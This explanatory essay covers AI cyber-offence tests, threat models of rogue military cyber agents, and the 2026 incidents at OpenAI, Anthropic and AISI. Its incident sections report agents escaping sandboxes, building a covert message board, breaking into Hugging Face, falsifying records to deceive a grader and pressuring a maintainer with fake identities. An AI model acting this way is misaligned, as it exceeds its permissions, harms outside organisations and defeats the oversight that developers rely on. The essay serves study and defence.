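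The test still favoured the attacker. Help Net Security reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against harmful use. Automated protection was running on the simulated computers, but no person or AI system responded to its alarms. AISI had also turned off one Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. The network was small and used none of the cloud services that most companies rely on. The most important problem was probably a configuration error that placed the agents further inside the network than AISI had intended. They still had no login credentials, but the error removed much of the work of getting in.

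Haigh said the result did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks without human help. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

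In an earlier evaluation, the security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and devices. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It found previously unknown flaws in widely used products, but solved none of the challenges in the hardest category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. AISI also called its own network hardened, so the two results seem to conflict, but they may measure different things. A network contains many machines and accounts, any of which may offer a way forward, and AISI's configuration error also helped the attack.

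An attacker that keeps looking for another way in is a particular problem for networks with forgotten gaps in their segmentation, such as the second port on the Polish wind farm's router. It is also a problem for plants that patch slowly. Haigh recommends fixing vulnerabilities within hours, but a plant may have to wait for a maintenance shutdown to install a patch. He advises organisations to replace or take offline any internet-facing systems they can't scan, patch or monitor.

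One-way links, physical key switches and separate gauges work as before, however many plans an attacker tries.

Monitoring is harder to judge, because none of these AISI ranges had a human team on watch. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor in most kinds of task, but it scored 52% on evasion tasks, against 51% for the older model. This is limited evidence, since those tasks belonged to a set of only 22 challenges. If the pattern holds elsewhere, agents have become better at breaking in but not much better at staying hidden, and watching the network would still be worthwhile.

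### Agents that start inside

Someone had to carry Stuxnet past the air gap at Natanz, but a utility that installs its own AI agent to run the pumps gives that agent an account and a connection to the equipment. Firewalls and air gaps don't stop a harmful command from the agent, because it is already on the protected side.

Least privilege then becomes more important, as with the pump agent that has no access to the chlorine dosing. However, the Zero Energy agents started inside the network without any login credentials, and in every completed run they obtained administrative control of the simulated company's research systems. A capable agent may therefore be able to exceed its account's permissions by exploiting flaws in the software that enforces them. Least privilege is more reliable if the agent's computer also has no cable or radio link to the chlorine equipment, because a software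 flaw then can't give the agent direct access.

An independent safety system works the same way whether a harmful command comes from the utility's agent, an intruder using the agent's account or a tired operator. It loses this advantage if the agent can also reprogram it, as the laptops at Natanz could reprogram the protection system.

The Zero Energy results don't clearly show how much of an agent's success comes from breaking in and how much from what it does afterwards. Mathur reports that AISI plans to test agents starting both outside and inside the network, which would help a utility compare the risk from an outsider's agent with the risk from its own. The agents in the Zero Energy tests were following instructions to attack, but a utility must also allow for acts that nobody authorized. An incident that AISI investigated after 122 runs with seven models raised this concern.

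### The effect of a million attempts

Three independent layers that each fail once in 100 attempts let through one attack in a million. That rate may still be unsafe, because an AI agent can keep trying again and again.

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

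1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For a million attempts at one chance in a million:

1 − (0.999999)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 0.368 = 0.632

So the attacker has about a 63% chance of getting in at least once. With 10,000 attempts the chance is about 1%, and with three million it is about 95%.

When *p* is small, the result depends almost entirely on *n* times *p*. Limiting an attacker to a tenth as many attempts helps a utility as much as making each attempt a tenth as likely to succeed. Doing both reduces the 63% to about 1%.

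A full attack costs too much for most people to try a million times. Help Net Security reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The Jakarta Post reports a time of just over five hours, presumably for an unusually fast run. A million runs at the median price would cost $168 million, which only a state or a very rich organisation could afford, but a successful criminal gang could afford a thousand runs for $168,000. The price is also falling. The median run with GPT-6 Astra cost $429. Small attempts, such as sending one deceptive email, are much cheaper.

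Real attempts are not independent, and their connections can help either side.

Repeated attempts often run into the same obstacle. If the right password is missing from the list of guesses, as it apparently was at the Mexican utility, going through the list again won't help. In the Zero Energy results, one model failed every time and two succeeded every time. This suggests that the choice of model mattered far more than luck, though it doesn't prove that the two successful models would always succeed. A model that failed one run in ten would still complete twelve in a row more than a quarter of the time.

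Suppose there is a 1% chance that a widely used controller has a flaw that lets one attack in 10,000 succeed, and that no attack succeeds without the flaw. The average chance of success per attempt is then one in a million. If a million attempts each had that chance independently, the probability of at least one success would be about 63%. Because all the attempts depend on the same flaw, the probability is only about 1%, but if the flaw exists, about 100 attempts succeed. When the attempts target different plants that use the controller, the attacker can disrupt many of them together. Compared with independent risks, a shared flaw can therefore reduce the chance of any harm while raising the chance of widespread harm. The existential framing gives most weight to the rare, widespread case.

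Learning raises the risk, because an agent that remembers what failed and improves has a better chance on later attempts. Suppose its chance of success on each attempt rises steadily from one in a million to three in a million over a million attempts. The average is two in a million, and the chance of at least one success rises to about 86%.

Defenders can also learn from an attacker's failed attempts. If the early failures set off an alarm and the utility disconnects the attacker after 1,000 attempts, the chance of success in the original example is only 0.1%. AISI's early ranges gave the defender no opportunity to respond in this way. If an agent's attempts on Cooling Tower were independent and each had a 30% chance of success, ten more attempts would include at least one success about 97% of the time. In a real plant, someone monitoring the system might stop the agent after its first failed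 attempt.

The simple calculation therefore tends to overstate the danger to a closely watched plant, and it can understate the danger where nobody notices failed attempts. If a plant still uses the factory password, the first attempt may succeed.

Repeated attempts most weaken controls that make each attempt unlikely to succeed, such as email filters and staff caution about suspicious messages. A limit on login attempts remains useful because it directly reduces the number of attempts.

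### Copying and computing power

Stuxnet could infect about 100,000 machines because it needed only an ordinary Windows computer to run. The most capable AI models require powerful processors, which few plants have, so simple malware is still more dangerous in this respect.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that models' success rate on its self-replication tests, which cover the skills a model would need to copy itself across the internet, rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. According to AISI, the five best models in the third quarter of 2025 did well at the early stages, obtaining money and computing power, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and remain there. AISI ran these tests in controlled, simplified settings. It judged that models were "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions", as quoted in Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible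 to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

A model would have to complete every stage to escape and survive, so its chance of doing so could be below the 60% average and no higher than its success rate on its weakest stage. But AISI's report covered models released up to October 2025, and the models that solved its cyber ranges came later and may also be better at replicating.

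If agents learn to copy themselves reliably, cleaning infected machines one at a time will become less effective, because any surviving copy could attack again with a different plan. Offline backups would still restore a controller, as they did at the Polish heating plant, but staff would have to keep the attacker out while they reloaded the programs.

For now, an agent does not need to run inside its target. It can run in a distant data centre and work over the network, so defenders can cut off its access by disconnecting the plant. Cutting outside connections did not work against Stuxnet, because any copies already in place could keep running after Iran blocked the worm's outside servers. An agent may leave ordinary malware behind, but that malware can't get new plans from the agent once the plant is disconnected.

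The AI company can also suspend an attacker's account. This becomes less useful as open-weight models improve, since an attacker can run one on private hardware without any company's permission. In 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones in AISI's internal cyber tests. AISI later measured a narrower gap, but warned that this did not show whether open models would match the more recent jumps in ability. According to Help Net Security, Haigh puts the gap at 4 to 6 months and expects open models with abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027. Once attackers have such models, a plant can still disconnect itself, but it can't count on an AI company to stop the attack.

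### Could military agents cause a catastrophe?

The argument so far concerns someone using an agent to attack a particular plant. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue that military AI cyber agents could cause a catastrophe across many systems without being superintelligent. They define such an agent as a fully autonomous system that plans and carries out cyberattacks for a state. They knew of no public evidence that any state had deployed one.

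Dubber and Lazar think AI safety researchers have described loss of control too vaguely, usually by imagining a superintelligence without explaining how it would do the damage. Researchers who study the ethics of military AI have instead concentrated on physical weapons such as armed drones. If one of these weapons runs out of control, it soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs. Dubber and Lazar compare a single rogue weapon to an industrial accident.

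Dubber and Lazar think military agents are likely to target infrastructure from the start, because a government can coerce another country by threatening its electricity, water or fuel. A government might also want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed its leaders or cut its communications. Dubber and Lazar call this a "cyber dead hand", and think it would appeal to smaller states that can't afford nuclear weapons. Competition then encourages governments to deploy the agents before testing them properly.

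Next, people lose control of the agent, either after deployment or because it escapes during development. A single copy on one set of computers would be fairly easy to stop. But if the agent had spread copies around the world, or divided itself among many machines, defenders would have to find every copy or part. Dubber and Lazar think removing it completely could require rebuilding large parts of the world's telecommunications. Meanwhile, it could keep attacking the services people need to live.

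This argument avoids one difficulty in Roko's scenario, which requires an AI adviser to develop hostile aims and hide them. A military agent already has instructions to attack infrastructure. It could cause a disaster by attacking the wrong country or by continuing after its government told it to stop.

The size of the predicted disaster also differs. Dubber and Lazar use the legal scholar Richard Posner's definition of catastrophe, which covers events of low or unknown probability that cause enormous losses. They place the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami at the lower end of the scale. Their argument could therefore be entirely correct without showing that humanity would die out or permanently lose control of its future.

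Dubber and Lazar consider three objections. One is that autonomous agents are too fragile, because AI models make mistakes in unfamiliar situations and an enemy would deliberately feed them misleading information. They reply that computer networks are easier to interpret than a battlefield, because network traffic follows published rules and carries labels. They also point to NotPetya and to WannaCry, another worm that spread around the world in 2017. Neither worm could adapt, yet together they did more than $14 billion in damage.

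The worms show that software can do great damage without being clever. They are weaker evidence that an agent would be reliable, because a worm repeats a few fixed steps while an agent has to make a long series of decisions. AISI's later ranges are better evidence of reliability, because agents completed long attacks in them. But nobody in those ranges was trying to mislead the agents, so the strongest part of the objection remains untested. Dubber and Lazar themselves accept that they can't dismiss it entirely.

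The second objection is that an AI model is so large that defenders would notice it being copied. Dubber and Lazar respond by citing several thefts in which hundreds of gigabytes left a network without timely detection, including the breach of the US health insurer Anthem and a 2024 leak at AT&T. They add that an agent could be selective about where it put full copies.

Those thefts show that large transfers can go unnoticed. But to keep operating, a copied model would also need someone's processors and electricity, perhaps for months, and the owner might notice the slow machines or the bill. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that dividing a model among distant computers would make it slower and harder to coordinate, but they think this is an engineering problem that well-funded states could solve within a few years. Remaining on new computers is the least supported step in the argument, because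 AISI found that models struggled to do it, although a state might design an agent with this ability instead of waiting for it to emerge.

The last objection is that governments could ban the agents by treaty, as they have tried to limit nuclear weapons. Dubber and Lazar doubt that this would work. Cyberweapons are cheap and easy to deny, and a state can't show inspectors the flaws it plans to exploit without making those flaws useless. Code also leaks, as when the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency and criminals soon had them. Dubber and Lazar think a ban would have little effect on the most reckless states and criminals, and could make defenders complacent.

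This resembles Narayanan and Kapoor's case against nonproliferation, but Dubber and Lazar still want some restrictions. They say governments should not give such agents to proxy groups, and that researchers should weigh the risks before publishing models capable of autonomous attacks. They also recommend research into AI systems that could detect and disable a rogue agent.

Much of the rest of their advice resembles standard industrial security guidance. They recommend that utilities segment their networks so that an agent that takes over a water controller can't move on to the power grid. They also recommend manual overrides that let people run water and energy systems locally when they can't trust the network. Their analogue backups include paper copies of critical records, manual signalling systems and recovery instructions that staff can follow without a computer.

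Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that many of these measures are old, and that organisations have neglected them because of cost, complexity and too much confidence in their digital defences. They want each system to be able to disconnect, keep providing a reduced service and recover, but they do not want utilities to return entirely to manual operation. An argument about losing control of AI therefore leads to many of the same controls that would have helped against Stuxnet, though people might need them for longer. The staff at Aliquippa had one pump station to run by hand. If a rogue agent remained on the internet for months, utilities might have to keep many systems isolated for just as long, with far fewer trained people than they had before automation.

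## What the AI agent incidents of 2026 show

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI agents had attacked, or tried to attack, real systems outside the tests they were taking. The July break-in at Hugging Face was the largest case and the one investigators have described most fully.

### The test and its barriers

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent gets a program with a particular flaw and has to use that flaw to extract a secret string of characters, the flag. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says such results help it decide what safeguards a model needs before release.

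To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without most of the safeguards its public products have. It switched off the filters that block help with cyberattacks. The agents also ran without the standing instructions that tell OpenAI's products to stay within bounds, and without the second AI model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company also was not monitoring the agents' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

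The remaining safeguard was containment. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet connection, and OpenAI did not intend agents in different sandboxes to communicate. But all of them could reach one shared server to fetch software packages, and that server was connected to the internet. Agents broke out of their sandboxes and used the server to communicate with one another and to reach the internet. The server was a common-cause weakness, like the FortiGate devices at the Polish wind farms, because two separate protections depended on it.

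### Two months of warnings

The behaviour first appeared during training. On 8 May an agent that could not reach the files it needed for a spreadsheet task tried to get them through the package server and failed. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking whether anyone had a file it was missing. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. By 26 May agents had used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the message board and the forbidden access.

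On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board, and the on-call responders advised that the run could continue. By then agents had administrator rights on the server, and on 4 July their traffic crashed it. Security staff investigated, found the intrusion, closed the routes they knew about and later rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board. Testing resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders of the response did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance.

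The agents had a new message board by the following evening. Unlike Stuxnet, they could look for another route themselves, so OpenAI's repairs delayed them by only about a day after testing resumed.

### Why the agents attacked

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Roughly 1,200 of them used the message board between 8 and 13 July, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to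 be highly persistent, and the rest came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

Most of the agents that used the board had tasks they could not solve. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They had also read the published paper on ExploitGym, which led them to believe that a grader would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by cheating. So they spent days looking for ways to deceive the grader.

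Wijk and colleagues think the attack grew out of that search, because the agents hoped Hugging Face's files would show how the grader worked. Hugging Face had reached a slightly different conclusion from the agents' logs. Its summary, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), describes an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI's grader did not check how an agent had obtained its flag, so the attack gained the agents nothing.

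Many agents recognised that they were doing something wrong. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few sabotaged the transfer of private data. But of the 533 agents active on the board at the height of the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. These agents had found the board and chosen to use it, while tens of thousands of others never did. The figure is therefore better evidence of how strongly agents can influence one another than of how a typical agent behaves.

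The agents also falsified records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, although all those that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests. The target was nearly always the automatic grader. Greenblatt (2026), a summary of the investigation with the same title, says that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. One of the most serious examples was a malicious code contribution with a misleading description.

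These findings have limits. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but they spent only six days on its premises, OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, and they did not examine how well its safeguards worked. They also had too many records to read, so they delegated much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They say it often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. Using one AI system to check another was the only practical way to investigate in the time available, but the two may have shared flaws, a risk an engineer would want to avoid.

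### Damage, detection and repair

Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, an average of about 160 an hour. OpenAI says the agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process datasets for Hugging Face, took full control of at least one production machine, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, all apparently related to the test or a similar one.

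Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without help from OpenAI. Its *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) credits a monitoring system that uses AI to pick out serious signals from everyday noise. The company found no tampering with its public models. It fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intruders had moved through its network over a weekend, so its earlier alerting may have been too slow.

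At that point Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity on the company's network, where agents had gained administrator control of a group of research computers. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's agents had first reached the internet from this test on 8 July, eleven days before the alarm.

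OpenAI then stopped the test, removed the package server from that research environment and shut down the model that had led the attack. It now runs untrusted code from models in stronger sandboxes, behind two separate layers of network isolation. Whenever it trains or tests a model with tools, it requires chain-of-thought monitoring if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a responder can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm, the activity has to pause. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority over them.

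According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had adjusted its monitoring methods before this test using what it learned from the incident, so the result may overstate how well the monitors work. An alert alone would not have been enough, since staff let the run continue after the June alarm. The 30-minute rule addresses that mistake more directly than better detection does.

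OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it already uses around its public products can make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym. But when tens of thousands of agents are running, even a hundredth of the original rate may produce a few break-ins, and one agent that finds a way out can pass the method to the others.

### The cases at Anthropic and AISI

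After the Hugging Face disclosures, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) summarises the results. In six runs, Claude models reached the open internet from a testing partner's environment, and in three incidents they gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months.

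Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. That figure doesn't measure how often Claude would attack a real system, because the models could do so only in runs where someone had left a connection open by mistake. The instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access. In one run Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, published a software package as part of its attack, and fifteen computers unrelated to the test ran it within about an hour. The model had reasoned that publishing the package would be a real attack on the real internet and was "not okay", but then decided that the environment must be staged and went ahead.

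AISI's case concerns 122 runs with seven models, for which it had allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, counts 17 unsanctioned actions, 15 by an agent running Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious action, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project by inventing several online identities and using them to pressure the maintainer. The maintainer saw through this and refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

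The institute also describes a smaller OpenAI case. An internal model had instructions to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. It spent about an hour looking for a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post them publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The institute says that in all the cases at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI, the testers had disabled some safety filters, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A security engineer can check for these three conditions before a test begins. The institute suspects that task difficulty also contributed, and OpenAI's figures on unsolved tasks support this.

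### A failure of containment

Commentators disagreed about how to classify the Hugging Face attack. Between July and September, the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published essays that called it a control failure, a normal accident and an early case of AI going rogue.

People who see a failure of containment hold OpenAI responsible. The computer scientist Cal Newport argues in *Did OpenAI’s New Model Go Rogue* that ExploitGym is designed to elicit breaking through restrictions and into servers. He sees "OpenAI's sloppiness" rather than a surprising new ability. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends that organisations isolate anything that executes code, give machine accounts few permissions and monitor how those accounts behave. SANS sells training in such methods, but the recommendations fit the timeline well, since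 many agents at OpenAI shared a single login to a server with an internet connection.

Newport wrote before the August reports, which revealed the message board and the cooperation among hundreds of agents. This behaviour is hard to describe as what ExploitGym is designed to elicit, because OpenAI gave each agent a separate task and did not want the agents to communicate. Newport's point about sloppiness has held up much better. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises OpenAI's report as admitting that the company missed several warnings or failed to act on them.

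In an interview quoted by the AI Now Institute, Heidy Khlaaf said that talk of autonomy lets OpenAI avoid responsibility and also makes its models look extremely powerful. OpenAI's first statement gives her suspicion some support. In it, the company called the incident "unprecedented" and, further down, encouraged defenders to apply for access to its most capable cyber models. Hugging Face also had an interest, since it hosts openly available models, and its chief executive said in the same statement that the incident proved the need for open access to AI. These interests are a good reason to distrust the companies' claims about the incident's significance, but a weaker reason to doubt the sequence of events, on which OpenAI and its victim largely agree.

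OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. The company offers evidence from training for this view, though it might also be a way to spread the blame. In several tasks, agents had earned rewards after getting around the intended restrictions, and this probing of the restrictions became more common as training went on. OpenAI had unintentionally taught the model some of the behaviour that its sandboxes later failed to contain.

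### A normal accident

The sociologist Charles Perrow introduced the term "normal accident" in 1984, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a normal accident, several small failures combine in a way that nobody foresaw. Perrow thought such accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts can affect one another in more ways than anyone can anticipate (interactive complexity) and in which trouble spreads faster than people can understand and stop it (tight coupling). He called them "normal" because they follow from the system's design and would happen eventually even under excellent management, not because they are frequent.

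*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) applies Perrow's theory of normal accidents to the Hugging Face attack. The incident was complex in Perrow's sense because several ordinary conditions combined through a package server in a way OpenAI had not expected. On their own, impossible test questions waste some computing time, persistence usually makes a model more useful, and training agents to cooperate is harmless when they are working on the same task.

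Tight coupling fits less well, because OpenAI had weeks to act before the attack. Its staff saw signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, and ending the test on any of these occasions would probably have prevented the attack. Once agents had found a way into Hugging Face on 11 July, hundreds joined within hours, and few organisations could have responded in time. A normal accident is one that good management could not have prevented, so calling the attack a normal accident excuses OpenAI too much.

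Perrow wanted society to consider redesigning or abandoning technologies that produce such accidents. The foundation's essay instead suggests that accepting some accidents can cost less than redesigning everything, and that an accident is useful when people can understand its cause. Its example is the Morris worm of 1988, which a graduate student released to measure the size of the early internet. A mistake in the code made the worm spread out of control, and it disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the network. The shock led to the first Computer Emergency Response Team, but an international network of such teams took until about 2005 to build. The essay warns that there will not be that much time with AI. Its optimism is also justified only if people can recover from the early accidents.

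Bruce Schneier asked how the Hugging Face attack differed from the Morris worm, since both were experiments that escaped. Losing control of software was not new. Morris realised within hours that he could no longer contain his worm, and the makers of Stuxnet could not recall theirs. But the Morris worm repeated the steps its author had written, whereas OpenAI's agents chose a company to attack, found flaws in its systems and divided the work among themselves.

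### An AI that went rogue

The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Loose* (2026) calls the incident an early example of AI that has "gone rogue", because the agents entered another company's network without anyone's knowledge or approval. Others reject the word because it suggests rebellion. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist, told Scientific American that the agents had not really run amok. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved with some caution.

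Both descriptions can be correct, because one concerns permission and the other concerns motive. Permission matters more to a security team, since a company has to replace stolen passwords whether or not the intruder meant harm. Motive matters more for predicting what an agent might do next, and here the evidence is fairly reassuring. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in these accounts shows them pursuing a larger aim.

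In *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (Schneier on Security, 2026), Schneier explains this behaviour by comparing AI agents with genies. He argues that people can never specify a goal completely in ordinary language, so a clever system can always fulfil a request in a way they didn't want. OpenAI can add a rule against stealing the answers, but it can't list every other shortcut in advance.

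This explanation fits Anthropic's case, where the instructions did not specify which systems were off limits, but it is less convincing for OpenAI's. According to Wijk and colleagues, the instructions clearly limited the agents to one particular flaw, and the agents discussed this rule at length while looking for ways around it. The model that was supposed to report only on Slack also had a clear instruction. Better wording would not have prevented this behavior, because the models understood what their developers wanted and did something else.

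### Controls that existed and steps that nobody requested

What the incidents mean for the security and existential framings depends partly on whether known controls, properly applied, would have stopped the agents, and partly on whether the agents took harmful steps that nobody had requested.

Known controls would probably have prevented the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI could have filled the package server in advance and then disconnected it from the internet, given each agent a separate login, or ended the test after the alarm in June. The agents found flaws that the server's makers did not know about, so patching would not have been enough, but disconnecting the server would still have worked. OpenAI acknowledged that its tighter controls slowed its research.

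After any accident, someone can find a control that would have prevented it and say that it wasn't "properly applied". If every failure counts as a misapplied control, no incident could show that controls are inadequate. Khlaaf's claim that basic engineering could have "perfectly" prevented the attack comes close to this reasoning. A fairer test would be to specify the controls beforehand and then let capable agents try to defeat them. OpenAI now plans to have its own models do this continuously.

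The other two cases are simpler. In Anthropic's case, checking for a live internet connection before the tests would have revealed the mistake. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so containment could not have stopped its agents, though real-time monitoring might have. An ordinary control worked in that case, because a person on the receiving side reviewed the code before accepting it.

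Nobody requested the harmful steps in any of these cases, but some agents acted more independently than others. Anthropic's testers had told Claude to break into systems it was supposed to regard as simulated, and the models attacked the wrong targets partly because people had given them false information. OpenAI's agents had orders to attack a program, and they went on to attack a company unrelated to their instructions. AISI's case is perhaps the most troubling, because an agent tried to deceive a real person by a method the testers had not suggested. The Institute for Security and Technology also considers it the most concerning of the three, for similar reasons.

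If known controls would have worked, the incidents support the security framing. A disconnected server protects Hugging Face equally well from an agent trying to cheat in a test, an agent hostile to people and a criminal with an agent's stolen password. The incidents also show that good defences at the target can make up for failures by the developer, since Hugging Face stopped the attack before OpenAI knew it had caused one.

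The agents' unrequested steps support a part of the existential framing that used to rest mainly on theory. Bostrom and Bengio argued that access and resources would be useful to a system with almost any goal. OpenAI's agents had a trivial goal, yet they collected passwords, took over computers and tried to alter records because these steps seemed useful. Some stopped their own tasks and gathered whatever might help the group. Bradley Love's claim that machines threaten people only when humans direct them "by malice or through carelessness" is now harder to defend, because although OpenAI was careless, nobody there directed the agents towards Hugging Face.

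The same argument predicts that a capable system will try to keep running. Some agents at OpenAI did the opposite, deliberately ending their own runs so that others could learn how the grader worked. An agent might reasonably give up one run if thousands of copies continue, so this does not refute the argument. But it suggests that researchers should look for attempts to preserve a group's work as well as a single agent's attempts to keep running.

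All of this evidence comes from agents that somebody caught. Anthropic found its cases only when it reviewed old records, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that Hugging Face was unusually well prepared because it uses AI for defence. A hospital or a small water utility might not have noticed the same intruders. METR has called for fuller investigations to examine, among other things, whether the agents would have done something worse in different circumstances. Wijk and colleagues did not have the scope to answer that question at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR expects a fuller investigation to take weeks or months.

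### How much control OpenAI lost

The case does not fit neatly into an all-or-nothing idea of loss of control. OpenAI could have shut its agents down on any day in July, but for eleven days it did not, because the people who could give that order did not know what the agents were doing. This might count as loss of control under the European Union's broad definition, but not under the International AI Safety Report's, because OpenAI had a clear way to regain control as soon as it checked what the agents were doing.

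The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, from February 2026, defines a scale of warning levels that starts at Level 0, normal operation. At Level 1, signs of trouble appear only in research or controlled tests. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in live systems, or several research findings that point to the same warning sign. Level 5, the highest, is a fundamental compromise of the mechanisms that keep AI under control. The institute places the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI at Level 2, because in each one agents acquired resources without authorisation and affected systems outside the test.

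The scale measures how far the warning signs have spread, so it is a poor guide to how much harm an incident did. A break-in across dozens of machines gets the same level as an attempted deception that one volunteer turned down. The three degrees that Stix and colleagues set out are better for comparing harm. On their scale, the Hugging Face attack was a "deviation", the mildest degree. The damage was far below that of a national emergency, and the two companies contained the attack within days of noticing it.

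The agents' model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, reportedly never left OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI could switch the model off even while the agents acted elsewhere on the internet. The essay *On the Loose* points out that, as a last resort, somebody could have cut the power to the machines by hand. This ability to shut the model down is the most important difference between the July attack and Dubber and Lazar's scenario, in which a rogue agent spreads copies of itself around the world.

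Cutting the power would have stopped the agents but would not have removed what they left behind. On 19 July, agents running a different OpenAI model found a secret key that earlier agents had left on the package server and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI also needed nine days to find every running version of the model, even though it owned every machine involved and wanted to stop the model. It stopped the test on 20 July, had closed all the known work on that family of models by 23 July, and found one more version still running on 29 July.

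## Whether a failure could be repaired afterwards

After the July attack, Hugging Face rebuilt its machines, OpenAI changed its rules, and investigators published what they had learned. Engineers have made power grids and refineries safer in the same way, by repairing what broke and studying why. This method requires survivors with the means to make repairs, and people who take the existential framing think a bad enough AI failure could leave no such survivors.

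### What makes a catastrophe existential

Bostrom's *Existential Risks* sorts dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and "endurable", while a genocide is local and "terminal" because it wipes out a people. An existential risk is global and terminal. Bostrom defines it as one whose bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

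A disaster can be enormous without being existential. Bostrom classes a conventional world war as endurable, though extremely horrible, because humanity could eventually recover from it.

In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) defines existential risks as those that threaten "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Ord lists three forms this could take: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, and an inescapable dystopia. People survive in the second and third, so the number of deaths doesn't determine whether a catastrophe is existential.

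A disaster can be unrecoverable in practice even if recovery remains possible. Suppose a disaster leaves a few thousand people with a one-in-a-million chance of rebuilding civilisation. They still have the potential to rebuild, but almost all the expected value of the future is gone. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves discusses whether a definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value. Lost expected value seems more useful for deciding what to prevent, since a one-in-a-million chance of repair is too small to rely on.

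Bostrom concludes that trial and error can't work for existential risks, and that the usual approach, "see what happens, limit damages, and learn from experience", has to give way to foresight and early action. Ord agrees that such risks "allow no second chances". Resilience, as Narayanan and Kapoor describe it, includes a good deal of preparation, but it also relies on recovering from some failures and doing better next time. This is sensible as long as the failures are endurable. Two people can therefore agree about everything that happened at Natanz and disagree about AI, because only one of them expects the next failure to be repairable.

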